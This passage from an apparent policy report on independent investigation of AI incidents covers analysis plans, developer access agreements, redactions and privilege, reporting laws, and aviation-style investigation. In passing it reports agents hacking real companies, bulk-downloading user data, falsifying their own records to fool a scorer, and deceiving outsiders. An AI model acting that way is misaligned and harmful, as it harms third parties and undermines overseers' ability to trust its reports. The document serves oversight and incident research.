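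### Should researchers fix the analysis beforehand?

A range from 1.1 to 2.9 runs from almost no acceleration to nearly triple the speed. People can find a defensible analysis near either end, depending on whether they want to reassure the public or argue for a pause, which is a strong reason to preregister the main analysis. The plan should specify which models count, whether unreleased ones are included, how to date them, and whether to fit a step, a change of slope or both. Researchers could test the rules on the 2024 speed-up before adopting them.

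The right analysis may not be known until the data arrive, because benchmarks become too easy and developers release different kinds of models. Researchers who wrote a plan in 2023, for example, would probably not have allowed for reasoning models. Most of the evidence METR found most informative came from outside the index, so a plan built around the index would have relied mainly on weaker evidence.

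The best compromise is to choose one main analysis and a short list of alternatives in advance, and to publish the results of all of them. Researchers could still add an analysis later if they label it as new and explain why they need it. The plan should also say what to do when it is uncertain whether the threshold has been crossed. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes the threshold of 2, which should be enough to start a study, because an unnecessary study does far less harm than an unnecessary pause in development.

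### A study begun after the jump

METR's analysis of OpenAI's pretraining loss shows what happens without a plan. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Its loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how badly it predicts text that it has not seen before. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. Models read text in small pieces called tokens. For each token, researchers take the probability pᵢ that the model gave to the correct one, then average the negative logarithms over all N tokens:

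L = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published this figure for 13 of the company's models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on OpenAI's own code (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Two days later, Cotra and Denain (2026) published METR's analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Before that date the loss fell by about 0.022 a year, and afterwards by about 0.156 a year, or 7.1 times as fast. At the old rate, the typical probability that a model assigns to the correct token rises by about 2% a year, and at the new rate by about 17%.

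METR was quick once it had the data, but the break had happened nine months earlier. Over those nine months, the loss would have fallen by about 0.12 at the new rate, compared with less than 0.02 at the old one. OpenAI could have seen this as each model finished training, but outsiders had no data to check against a trigger. A dormant protocol would need developers to report each new loss figure to an outside body, in confidence if necessary.

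Cotra and Denain also had to choose the date of the break after seeing the data. Some date will always fit best, even in data with no real break, so the factor of seven is more a description of what happened than a test of a prediction. They left OpenAI's newest internal model out of the fit, which at least kept one unreleased result from determining the answer.

A standard list of explanations could have prevented a complaint from gw (2026), who thinks METR should have included delayed scaling as the null hypothesis to beat. *gw's Shortform* argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that a new model in about March 2026 combined two years of delayed improvements. The company could then use its spare compute for several larger training runs in quick succession. This explanation is plausible, and researchers could test it with dated records of when OpenAI's staff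 developed each improvement. They could also check whether progress slows once the backlog runs out. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute instead of dates, which would test the part of gw's explanation about larger training runs.

The jump might also be partly a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord has raised this concern. Mowshowitz doubts it but notes that the test data is small. OpenAI also changed how its models split text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can change the average loss per token. If a document has 1,000 tokens and an average loss of 0.5, its total loss is 500. If a new method splits it into 900 tokens and the total stays the same, the average rises to 0.56, even though the model predicts the document equally well. Reporting the loss per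 character would avoid this problem. It is unclear whether OpenAI corrected for the new tokenization, but the change came well before 2026, so it can't easily explain a break in February of that year.

### Is perplexity a good yardstick?

Pachocki wants developers to use perplexity to compare models and set shared safety limits. Perplexity has stayed useful while most other benchmarks became too easy, because a model can always predict a little better.

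Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied in December. His post, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but objected to basing a limit on it because it doesn't account for reinforcement learning. In this second stage of training, models learn to solve problems and act as assistants, so loss misses much of what makes them capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) highlights two more objections from the post: a limit on pretraining would give companies a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and companies could use the waiting time to find better ways to train models.

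The first objection is the most serious for a trigger, because one that used only loss would have missed the arrival of reasoning models, one of the largest jumps of the decade. According to Lorica, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Mowshowitz reports that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 also had similar losses, though they were released almost three years apart.

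The opposite happened in 2026, when OpenAI's loss broke from its trend but two indices built from test scores did not, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they benefit from writing longer answers.

Kaplan's other objections matter less for starting a study than for limiting development. A developer has a strong motive to game a metric that could stop it from training its next model, but a weaker one if the metric only triggers a study. A dormant protocol should therefore track both loss and test scores, and start when either one jumps. Researchers would look at pretraining if only the loss jumped, and at reinforcement learning, tools and leaked test items if only the scores did.

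## What must be approved before outsiders can investigate?

The developer controls nearly everything an outsider needs to study an incident or a capability jump, so a dormant protocol is of little use until the developer agrees to it. Investigators need eight permissions, most of which a developer could grant in advance. The hardest to settle is how much evidence the investigators may publish.

### The eight permissions

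The developer's legal and security teams grant access to *transcripts and staff*. They are slow in a crisis because the engineers who can find the records also have to contain the incident, and the lawyers don't yet know what is in the records. A prior agreement can list the types of record, set the rule for selecting them, and provide accounts and laptops. It should also cover refusals. Anthropic could decline individual requests during METR's autumn assessment of research speed at the company, according to Brinsa, although METR got more access than it had expected. A developer could promise to answer every request within two working days and let the investigators publish the number of requests it refused.

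The developer's security team also has to approve *use of the model with its safeguards off*. Filters that block hacking would prevent investigators from reproducing a hacking incident, and Anthropic ran its models without those filters in all four of its incidents. But a request made after an incident comes at a bad time, because the model has just attacked somebody. Anthropic now requires outside partners to meet certain conditions before running unreleased models without cyber safeguards, and an investigator could meet them before an incident happens.

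This permission should also cover the scaffolding, which is the software around the model. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, warns that people who test only the model may miss the scaffolding's effect, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Investigators should ask for model access explicitly, because access to documents doesn't automatically include it. METR neither requested nor received a chance to try Anthropic's unreleased models during the autumn assessment.

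The developer usually has to supply the *computing budget* as well, since it won't want confidential transcripts to leave its systems. In a crisis, somebody has to take that capacity from other work. OpenAI raised its investigators' processing limit tenfold between their first and third visits. Anthropic gave METR free tokens for the autumn assessment, and METR used them mostly for data analysis, according to Bot Mutiny. A developer can guarantee a minimum rate in advance, but the rate investigators need depends on the number of transcripts. If the 481 million transcripts Anthropic searched averaged 50,000 tokens each (an invented figure), reading them all once at OpenAI's highest limit would take about 42 days. Reading only the 9.2 million that the first scan flagged would take about 19 hours.

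*Security vetting*, which means checking the investigators and the organisation they work for, is a reasonable demand. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole one of its keys for running public AI models and used up a substantial amount of credits. In May, attackers tried to reach internal data through a part of its systems that METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but it treated both events as near-misses and spent more on security. Vetting takes time, so a developer should vet named investigators and their deputies in advance and renew the checks every year. Having investigators work on company laptops also reduces the risk of leaks, though the company may then be able to see what they search for.

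An *ethics review* is necessary when transcripts contain people's data. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded user data in bulk from a real company, whose users had never agreed to take part in research. An ethics board can't assess the details until it knows whose data the agent took. But it can approve a template beforehand and promise a quick ruling on the rest, as Peek and colleagues' board did.

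Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a useful alternative for studying ordinary customers' conversations. Three outside groups designed their own studies, Anthropic collected the data through a privacy-preserving tool, and the groups analysed the aggregate results. Investigators could use this method to measure how common a behaviour is without reading anybody's messages. It is less suitable for investigating the incident itself, because the developer would be collecting evidence about its own conduct.

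Staff also need *waivers of confidentiality*, or they won't know what they may tell an outsider, and a lawyer may have to sit in on every interview. The developer can waive its own confidentiality in advance, but not anybody else's. One outside partner built the tests in all four Anthropic incidents, and investigators might want to see how it designed them. Developers should include a clause in their contracts with such partners that allows investigators to see this. They can't do the same with the companies an agent attacks, because nobody knows in advance which companies those will be.

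The developer also has to agree to the *publication terms*, which cover vetoes, redactions and deadlines. These terms are slow to negotiate once the developer has something to hide, but it could settle almost all of them with the investigators before an incident.

*Funding* comes from charities and governments, whose normal application process is far too slow for an incident. METR's *Updates* reports commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, partly for investigating AI incidents, so METR can start without applying for a grant. IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), a Chinese news report, states that Anthropic doesn't pay METR and that METR accepts no donations from AI companies or their staff. However, METR's funders include AISI, which wanted METR to review AISI's own incident. Having several funders reduces such conflicts of interest but doesn't remove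 them.

Free computing raises a similar problem. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires that evaluators not depend on the company financially or operationally, but an investigator who uses Anthropic's laptops, office and tokens does depend on it operationally. This seems acceptable if someone else pays the investigator's salary and the developer can't cut the computing budget partway through the investigation.

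### Two agreements at Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that it had signed an agreement for METR to investigate its four incidents. On 15 October, it announced a standing arrangement under which METR staff work inside the company before any particular incident occurs. The Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) gives the most detail on the October arrangement's publication terms.

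| | September agreement | October standing arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Four incidents with Claude models | Anthropic's models, incidents and safety practices |
| Length | Eight weeks; both sides must agree to extend it | Ongoing |
| Records | Wide access, including transcripts from outside the incident window | Internal tools, roughly as Anthropic's own risk team has them, for six METR employees |
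| Staff | May share confidential information | Encouraged to share it as they would with colleagues working on risk |
| Publication | No terms in Anthropic's summary | No veto; redaction only in narrow categories set beforehand |
| Disputes over redaction | No terms in Anthropic's summary | Anthropic decides what the categories cover; METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified |

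The September agreement gives much wider access than OpenAI's terms, which limited investigators to dates the company chose and let it redact almost anything non-public. Transcripts from outside the incident window are particularly valuable because they can show whether the behaviour began earlier. The main weakness is that Anthropic could refuse an extension. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary, but a stronger contract would extend the investigation automatically while any of METR's requests remained unanswered.

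METR had not published any findings on the four incidents by 23 November, though its list of posts included two reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and the assessment of its research speed. This isn't yet a bad sign, because eight weeks from 30 September would end on 25 November, and the OpenAI report took another ten days after the investigators' last visit. Until METR publishes, outsiders can't judge whether the wider access led to better findings.

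The October arrangement is the closest any developer has come to granting the permissions a dormant protocol needs. The accounts, equipment and waivers are ready, so METR could start work on the day of an incident. To turn the arrangement into a protocol, the two sides would have to agree on what would trigger an investigation and who would then drop other work.

It also replaced much weaker terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under an earlier agreement that let Anthropic veto publication altogether, and they based it only on the company's internal risk report.

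Critics doubt that better terms are enough. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, has close social ties to Anthropic, and holds authority that Anthropic can revoke at any time. Gyges wrote this in September, after Anthropic's chief executive had proposed the arrangement but before the company announced the details. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared building that also hosts some of them. Similar ties might require an accountant to withdraw from an audit.

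Revocation matters most for a dormant protocol, because a permission that the developer can cancel on the day of an incident is worth very little. Anthropic compares the evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank can't remove its examiners. A contract could partly fix this by requiring 90 days' notice of cancellation and forbidding it during an open investigation.

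### The dispute over the November assessment

METR published its assessment of research speed at Anthropic on 5 November, three weeks after the company announced the standing arrangement. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them. The company said it wanted to withhold confidential details that could help competitors move faster.

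This tested the October terms only indirectly, because Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information in the assessment, not just material in preset categories. METR started work on 12 August, two months before Anthropic announced those categories.

The narrower terms might not have protected much of the evidence from redaction. The categories include information about model architectures, and Anthropic's October announcement gives compute and training information as examples of commercially sensitive material. If a category covers training, Anthropic could have removed many of the same passages. The clearer improvement is that METR can now say whether it thinks a redaction is justified. In November, METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, according to Brinsa, and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

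METR gave readers a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It added that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had removed. In a companion review published the same day, METR described every redaction important to its conclusions. These descriptions are useful, but others can't use them to check the reasoning.

The strength of a company's formal right to redact doesn't reliably predict how much it will remove. Jurkovic and colleagues worked under a veto, and Anthropic redacted nothing. In March, METR (2026) examined five redactions when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the sabotage risks of Claude Opus 4.6. Each had a stated reason, and METR thought that disclosing the passages would have had some downside for Anthropic and little benefit for the public. In the autumn, METR saw far more sensitive data, and Anthropic redacted far more.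 Deeper access improves an investigation, but it also exposes more material that the company may want to keep confidential.

This should be a bigger problem for capability jumps than for incidents. The best evidence about a jump is often the training method that caused it, which competitors would want. A record of an agent breaking into a server has less commercial value, and Anthropic has published the full transcript of its most serious incident. But OpenAI withheld most of the quotations from its agents' reasoning, so companies may still want to protect incident transcripts.

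Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and trade, also asked Anthropic for the unredacted assessment on 27 November. Pip White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December. In *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) said that the information was highly commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard to verify, and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

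Byrne (2026) replied the same day in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, accepting that there was a case for withholding the material from publication but asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne has the better argument. Anthropic's stated worry is that competitors will learn its methods, but they would learn little from a committee reading a confidential copy. The remaining risk is a leak, which Anthropic could reduce by letting members read the report in a secure room without taking a copy away.

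### When findings become evidence

A developer also has a legal reason to keep findings private. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*). Some of the most useful things an engineer could tell an investigator are early warnings and internal admissions that a safeguard was weak. Lawyers will want every one of these in a case about what was foreseeable.

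METR and Redwood Research had agreed not to study whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective, and that question is now the subject of the lawsuit. Whatever the original reason for the exclusion, a company that expects to be sued has a strong motive to insist on the same exclusion in future investigations.

American companies can protect some of their internal findings through legal privilege. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications with lawyers made to get legal advice. A related rule protects material that a company or its lawyers prepare because they expect a lawsuit. Suppose an engineer in the invented Friday-night break-in knew in March that nobody had tested the network's connection. If she writes this in an ordinary incident report, the company that the agent attacked can probably get the report and use it in court. If she writes it to her employer's lawyers because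 they need it to give legal advice, the message is probably protected. Privilege doesn't cover the fact itself, so the other side can still ask her under oath when she knew.

A company therefore has good reason to let its lawyers run the investigation. But sharing their findings with METR could weaken the findings' legal protection, so outsiders may never see the company's most candid analysis. The company can't safely publish only the flattering parts either. If it relies on a privileged investigation to defend itself, a court may order it to hand over related material, since judges don't like parties using privileged findings that help them while withholding the rest.

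Privileged material is one of the preset redaction categories in Anthropic's standing arrangement. This is normal for a contract, but a developer could try to put a whole investigation in that category by sending every document about the incident through its lawyers. METR could object publicly, but it couldn't reveal what the documents contained.

### Possible remedies

The simplest remedy is to run two separate inquiries. Engineers and outside investigators establish what the agent did, and the company accepts that their findings may be used in court. Lawyers separately advise on who is liable, and that advice stays private. However, staff may have to answer the same questions twice, and they will probably be more careful in the interview that isn't protected from disclosure.

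Lawmakers could go further and bar the use of safety investigators' reports in damages suits. US law already does this for the accident reports of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes. Under such a law, engineers could speak more freely, but victims might find it harder to prove their case. The best compromise is to protect the investigators' analysis and leave the transcripts and logs available to the courts. This would need legislation, and a law limited to damages suits might not cover a case brought by a state.

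A neutral referee could settle arguments about redactions, much as courts already do. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Sealing Motions in Bartz et al v. Anthropic PBC* (2026) describes an "epidemic of oversealing" by both sides of the lawsuit. The judge denied every request for secrecy then pending, and the parties came back with narrower ones. A later order approved only the latest, narrower redactions and rejected the rest.

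This suggests that companies ask for less secrecy when somebody else makes the decision. A referee for AI investigations would need technical knowledge and security vetting, and would be one more person who knows the company's secrets. The referee's review would also take time, so the contract should set a deadline, perhaps ten days, after which the investigators can publish every passage that the referee has not blocked.

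Finally, the company could agree to release redacted evidence after a fixed delay. METR's estimate implies that Anthropic has recently progressed about twice as fast as before, so its training secrets may lose their value quickly. But fast progress also makes late evidence less useful, because the models it covers may have been replaced within a year of the assessment. Delayed release is therefore better for checking whether METR's judgement was sound than for deciding what to do about a current model.

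### What can be approved in advance

The table splits some of the eight permissions because a developer can grant one part today but can't sensibly grant another until it knows what happened.

| Permission | When to grant it (this report's judgement) | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | Outright | A reserve from several funders, available as soon as the protocol starts |
| Security vetting | Outright | Named investigators and deputies; yearly renewal |
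| Waiver of the developer's own confidentiality | Outright | A written notice to all staff, with protection from punishment for talking to investigators |
| Right to publish | Outright | No veto; investigators may describe and criticise every redaction |
| Transcripts and staff interviews | With conditions | Work on secure machines; a time limit for answering requests |
| Computing budget | With conditions | A guaranteed minimum, with more for larger sets of transcripts |
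| Redactions | With conditions | Narrow preset categories, a referee and a deadline |
| Ethics review | With conditions | An approved template, with a quick ruling on the particular case |
| Use of models with safeguards off | With conditions | Qualified investigators and an isolated set of machines |
| Use of the model that caused the incident | After the facts are known | The security team must first judge whether anybody can run it safely |
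| Victims' data and confidential information | After the facts are known | The affected people and companies must have a say |
| Waiver of legal privilege | After the facts are known | The company can't judge the cost until it knows what the documents contain |

Access to the model that caused the incident is the hardest thing to approve in advance, because a developer can't responsibly promise access to a model it hasn't built yet. The developer can instead commit to having a named person decide on access within a week, giving written reasons for any refusal, and keeping the weights until the investigators have had a chance to challenge the decision.

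## How would labs, safety institutes and academics coordinate?

A contract between one developer and one investigator may not be enough, because an incident can involve several organisations. When AISI's agents misbehaved during a test, AISI had designed the test, Anthropic and OpenAI had made the models, and the targets were members of the public. Each held different evidence. The leading developers have already agreed to warn one another about dangers, and new laws require them to report some incidents to governments, but nobody has settled who would run a joint investigation.

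### What the parties need to agree

Six decisions come up whichever organisations sign. The suggested rules mostly respond to what went wrong in the summer of 2026.

| Decision | Suggested rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Who declares activation? | Any one signatory can freeze the records; a second must agree before the full study starts | A developer acting alone could delay, but false alarms should be cheap |
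| Who leads? | An organisation that neither made the model nor designed the test | AISI had misconfigured the test it was investigating |
| Who holds the data? | The developer keeps the originals; the lead investigator controls a sealed copy | The developer shouldn't be able to choose which records count |
| Who checks the findings? | A second team with access to the same records | The first drafts at OpenAI were based on a minority of the evidence |
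| What do rivals learn? | The conditions that led to the incident, within a day | They may be running a similar test |
| When does the public learn? | Basic facts within a week; causes once somebody has tested them | Anthropic had to withdraw its first explanation |

The rule about rivals also needs to cover what they must do with the warning. OpenAI acknowledged its break-in publicly on 21 July, and Anthropic stopped its own hacking tests two days later. Yet on 25 July, agents at AISI began attacking real targets during a test with open internet access. AISI didn't need a confidential warning, because the news was already public. An agreement could require everyone who receives a warning to pause any test with the same conditions until someone has checked it.

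### The developers' sharing agreement

In March 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information. Six companies took part in the first stage: Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 brief, they can share three kinds of information:

- weaknesses in models, such as ways to get round their safeguards
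- threats, such as attempts to steal or tamper with a model
- dangerous capabilities, including hacking and acting autonomously

Recipients may use the information only for nine listed safety or security purposes, including safety research, testing models and preparing for incidents. A developer could therefore use a rival's warning to improve its own dormant protocol.

The agreement is much less useful for investigating an incident. An agent's ability to break into a company would probably count as a dangerous capability, but the list has no category for a model's willingness to misuse its abilities, which was the more worrying discovery in 2026. The brief describes no joint investigations and no shared store of evidence. Academics and governments weren't part of the first stage, though the Forum is exploring ways to share with governments.

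The Forum reports that sharing has led to concrete safety improvements at its member companies but gives no examples. Anthropic started its search in July because of OpenAI's public disclosure, so there is no sign that the private channel helped in that case.

The brief also warns that companies will share less if telling a rival about a near-miss automatically creates a duty to report it to a government. Keeping sharing separate from reporting would avoid this, but a regulator might then be the last to hear about a dangerous pattern. A reasonable compromise is to let companies share near-misses freely and require a report only when the incident meets the legal definition.

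### What the law requires

The EU and California have reporting duties in force, and New York's begin on 1 January 2027. California's are in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53. New York's are in the RAISE Act, whose final terms come from an amendment that the New York State Senate (2026) printed in January. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March, according to the law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). In the EU, the AI Act contains the basic duty, and the voluntary code of practice adds deadlines for the companies that sign it. The Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, summarizes those deadlines.

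| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Investigation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | A serious incident: death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of fundamental-rights law | Act: without undue delay. Code: 2 to 15 days by severity, updates every four weeks, final report within 60 days of resolution | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The code requires the developer to analyse the causes |
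| SB 53 (California) | A critical safety incident, which has four types | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour cases, a suitable authority such as the police | No, only a report |
| RAISE Act (New York), from January 2027 | The same four types | 72 hours after the developer concludes, or has good reason to believe, that an incident has happened; 24 hours for the same imminent risks | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | No, only a report |

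The four types of incident in the American laws are narrow. Two require death or injury, one after somebody steals or tampers with a model and the other after the developer loses control of it. A third covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring. It applies only outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour, and only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

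Most of the 2026 incidents would probably not have qualified. Nobody died, and the known damage was far below $1 billion. The agents at AISI deceived outsiders, but the fourth type covers only deception of the developer. OpenAI's case comes closest to qualifying, because some of its agents falsified their own records to fool a scorer, but lawyers could still argue over whether small tampering experiments showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

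Both states also limit the duty to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. As training becomes more efficient, dangerous models could fall below that threshold. California requires a yearly review of the definition, but changing it would still take new legislation.

A company could meet SB 53's requirements with a very short report giving the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a plain description and whether the company was using the model internally. The Office of Emergency Services must review the report but has no duty to investigate. Academics would learn very little from these reports, because they are exempt from public records requests and the office will publish only anonymised totals, starting in 2027.

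Neither state law has a trigger for a capability jump. The closest substitute is a requirement that large developers send the state a summary of catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. A jump could appear in that summary, but only if the developer considered it a risk.

Earlier drafts in both California and New York would have required outside audits. An analysis by the California State Assembly describes amendments that would have required them yearly, starting in 2030 to give the audit industry time to grow. California's final law has no such requirement. New York also dropped outside audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

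New York's new office can write further rules, including on what information companies must provide after an incident. It could use this power to ask every large developer for a dormant protocol. Large developers will also share the office's running costs, which is a sensible way to fund investigators without letting a company choose or pay its own.

The EU's AI Office has the strongest powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and appoint independent experts to evaluate them on its behalf. It could therefore order the sort of access that METR and Redwood Research had to negotiate, if the law covers the model.

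### Does EU law cover internal tests?

The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic happened during testing, and the AI Act has two relevant exemptions. One is for models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. The other is for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a legal commentary, calls it an open question whether the Act covers models that a company uses only internally.

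Several lawyers told reporters in October that the exemption puts these tests out of the EU's reach (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). They argue that a hacking test on an unreleased model is testing before release. Most of the agents in the attack on Hugging Face ran such a model.

There are also good arguments against applying the exemptions. The exemption for testing ends once a model is on the market, so it is weaker for a released model that misbehaves in a later test. It also excludes "testing in real world conditions". An agent that attacks a real company is acting in the real world, but the exclusion may not cover it, because the Act defines such testing as a planned trial outside a laboratory or simulation, and OpenAI and Anthropic thought their agents were confined. The research exemption is also hard to apply to a model that a company is developing mainly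 for sale.

Commentators disagree about whether the EU AI Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that it did, but that future incidents might escape the duty. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that it did. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that models they keep in-house fall outside the Act.

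The AI Office may soon have to take a position on the lab incidents. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Commission said only that it was still assessing the replies.

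Whichever side wins, the dispute is another reason for a dormant protocol to have a wider trigger than the legal definition of an incident.

### How air accident investigations work

Aviation has the best-known system for investigating accidents with the help of the companies involved. In the United States, a permanent agency, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), is responsible. It doesn't regulate airlines or certify aircraft, so it can criticise the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A major investigation has five main steps:

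1. The airline notifies the NTSB immediately. Ortega points out that it must also report some malfunctions that harmed nobody, such as a fire in flight.
2. The NTSB sends a team of specialists who have been on call. One investigator is in charge, and others lead groups on subjects such as engines, weather and crew performance.
3. The NTSB admits organisations with useful technical knowledge as *parties*. These usually include the airline, the manufacturer and the pilots' union, and the FAA takes part by right. Each sends technical staff, who help to examine the wreckage and check the facts. Lawyers and insurers can't represent a party.
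4. The NTSB's staff write the analysis without the parties. A party can submit its own proposed conclusions, which the NTSB publishes, but the members of the Board decide on the probable cause.
5. The NTSB recommends changes. It can't order them, but the FAA has to reply formally.

The legal ban on using NTSB reports in damages suits covers the Board's conclusions about cause, but investigators' factual reports are generally available to both sides. Victims can still sue, and the NTSB avoids becoming an expert witness for either side.

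Companies benefit from taking part in an investigation because they learn early what failed and can start fixing it, but they can also be removed. In 2018, the NTSB removed Tesla as a party to its investigation of a fatal crash involving the company's driver-assistance software, after Tesla published information about the crash while the investigation was still under way. Tesla said it had withdrawn. The investigation continued because the NTSB could still demand the evidence.

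The NTSB's party system would suit AI in one important respect. A developer's engineers know the model and its scaffolding better than any outsider, just as an engine maker knows its engine, so they should take part in an investigation but not write its conclusions. METR and Redwood did write their own conclusions at OpenAI, but the company chose the dates and edited the published version, which an NTSB party cannot do.

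### Where the comparison breaks down

The clearest difference between aviation and AI investigations is legal power. An aircraft manufacturer can't refuse the NTSB access to wreckage or relevant records, but an American AI developer can turn away an outside investigator who has no contract or court order. The NTSB's party system works partly because an investigation goes ahead even if a company doesn't take part. If a developer leaves a voluntary AI investigation, the remaining investigators usually lose access to the evidence.

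Trade secrets are also a bigger problem in AI than in aviation. The NTSB has rules for protecting the confidential designs it handles, but a few pages on a training method might save a rival months of work, which is far more than a competitor could learn from a broken wing. For many AI incidents, investigators could avoid most of this risk by starting with the transcripts and asking for training records only if they need them.

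Aircraft accidents are also hard to hide, so the NTSB would hear about most of them even without reports from operators. An AI investigation body would depend on developers to monitor their agents and report what they find, because a company may not notice an AI agent in its systems.

The NTSB often takes one or two years to publish a final report, and by then a developer would probably have replaced the AI model several times. The NTSB's preliminary reports are a better example to follow. They usually appear within about a month and describe the facts without determining a cause.

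Nuclear power may be a closer comparison in one way, because the evidence is also held at the company's site. Ortega describes how the US nuclear regulator permanently placed at least two inspectors at every plant after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. METR's staff have a similar position at Anthropic, but they are there only by invitation.

### Proposals for AI

Ortega borrows from aviation, nuclear power and biological research to design a compulsory system run by a government agency. The preparatory phase is the most useful part for a dormant protocol. Before a model is released, the developer writes the safety claims that define an incident, and the developer and the agency each name a contact person. They could use a 24-hour phone line or a ready-made form for describing what happened, its effects and what the developer has done so far.

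Developers could avoid having to report incidents by making very few claims. Ortega suggests letting the agency review the claims before release and require broad ones, such as a claim that the model poses no unacceptable hacking risk. After an incident at one developer, the agency could order all relevant developers to improve their safeguards. If the system had also covered internal testing, this power would have been valuable in July, when three organisations had similar weaknesses in their tests.

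In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) rely more on private auditors, who would examine companies regularly and return after major changes or serious incidents. They describe four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. Auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them at the lower levels, but could rule out significant deception by the company at the highest. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1, the best of current practice, for advanced AI in general, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They consider levels 3 and 4 technically and organisationally impossible for now.

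Incident reports could use a similar scale. If each draft of the OpenAI investigation had been labeled with its level, readers would have known at once how complete its evidence was. Investigators should accept that they can't yet reach the highest level, even if a company cooperates fully.

Another advantage of regular audits is that the auditors already know the company's systems when something goes wrong. However, they might have to explain why they missed the problem, so for a serious incident it would be better for a different team to lead and the regular auditor to supply information.

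Both proposals could be improved by dividing the work according to the kind of judgement it requires, particularly in the first three days. The developer would secure the records and write a preliminary account that separates observations from guesses. Outside evaluators would then test that account and list other explanations. Officials would decide whether to suspend the model or warn other countries, because technical experts have no authority to impose the burdens of those decisions on everyone else. A separate body would later review how all three groups performed.

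Information can be divided among the groups in the same way. By the third day, the public might know whether the developer has suspended the model, who is investigating and when to expect the next update. Officials and evaluators would see much more, and only the people repairing a security flaw would need the details of how to exploit it. The main weakness is that this arrangement needs officials who have the legal power to act and know enough to do so within three days, and few governments have such people on call.

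These ideas work better together. Ortega's agency would have the power to demand evidence, accredited auditors could supply the investigators, and the division of judgements would determine when each of them acts.

### Obstacles

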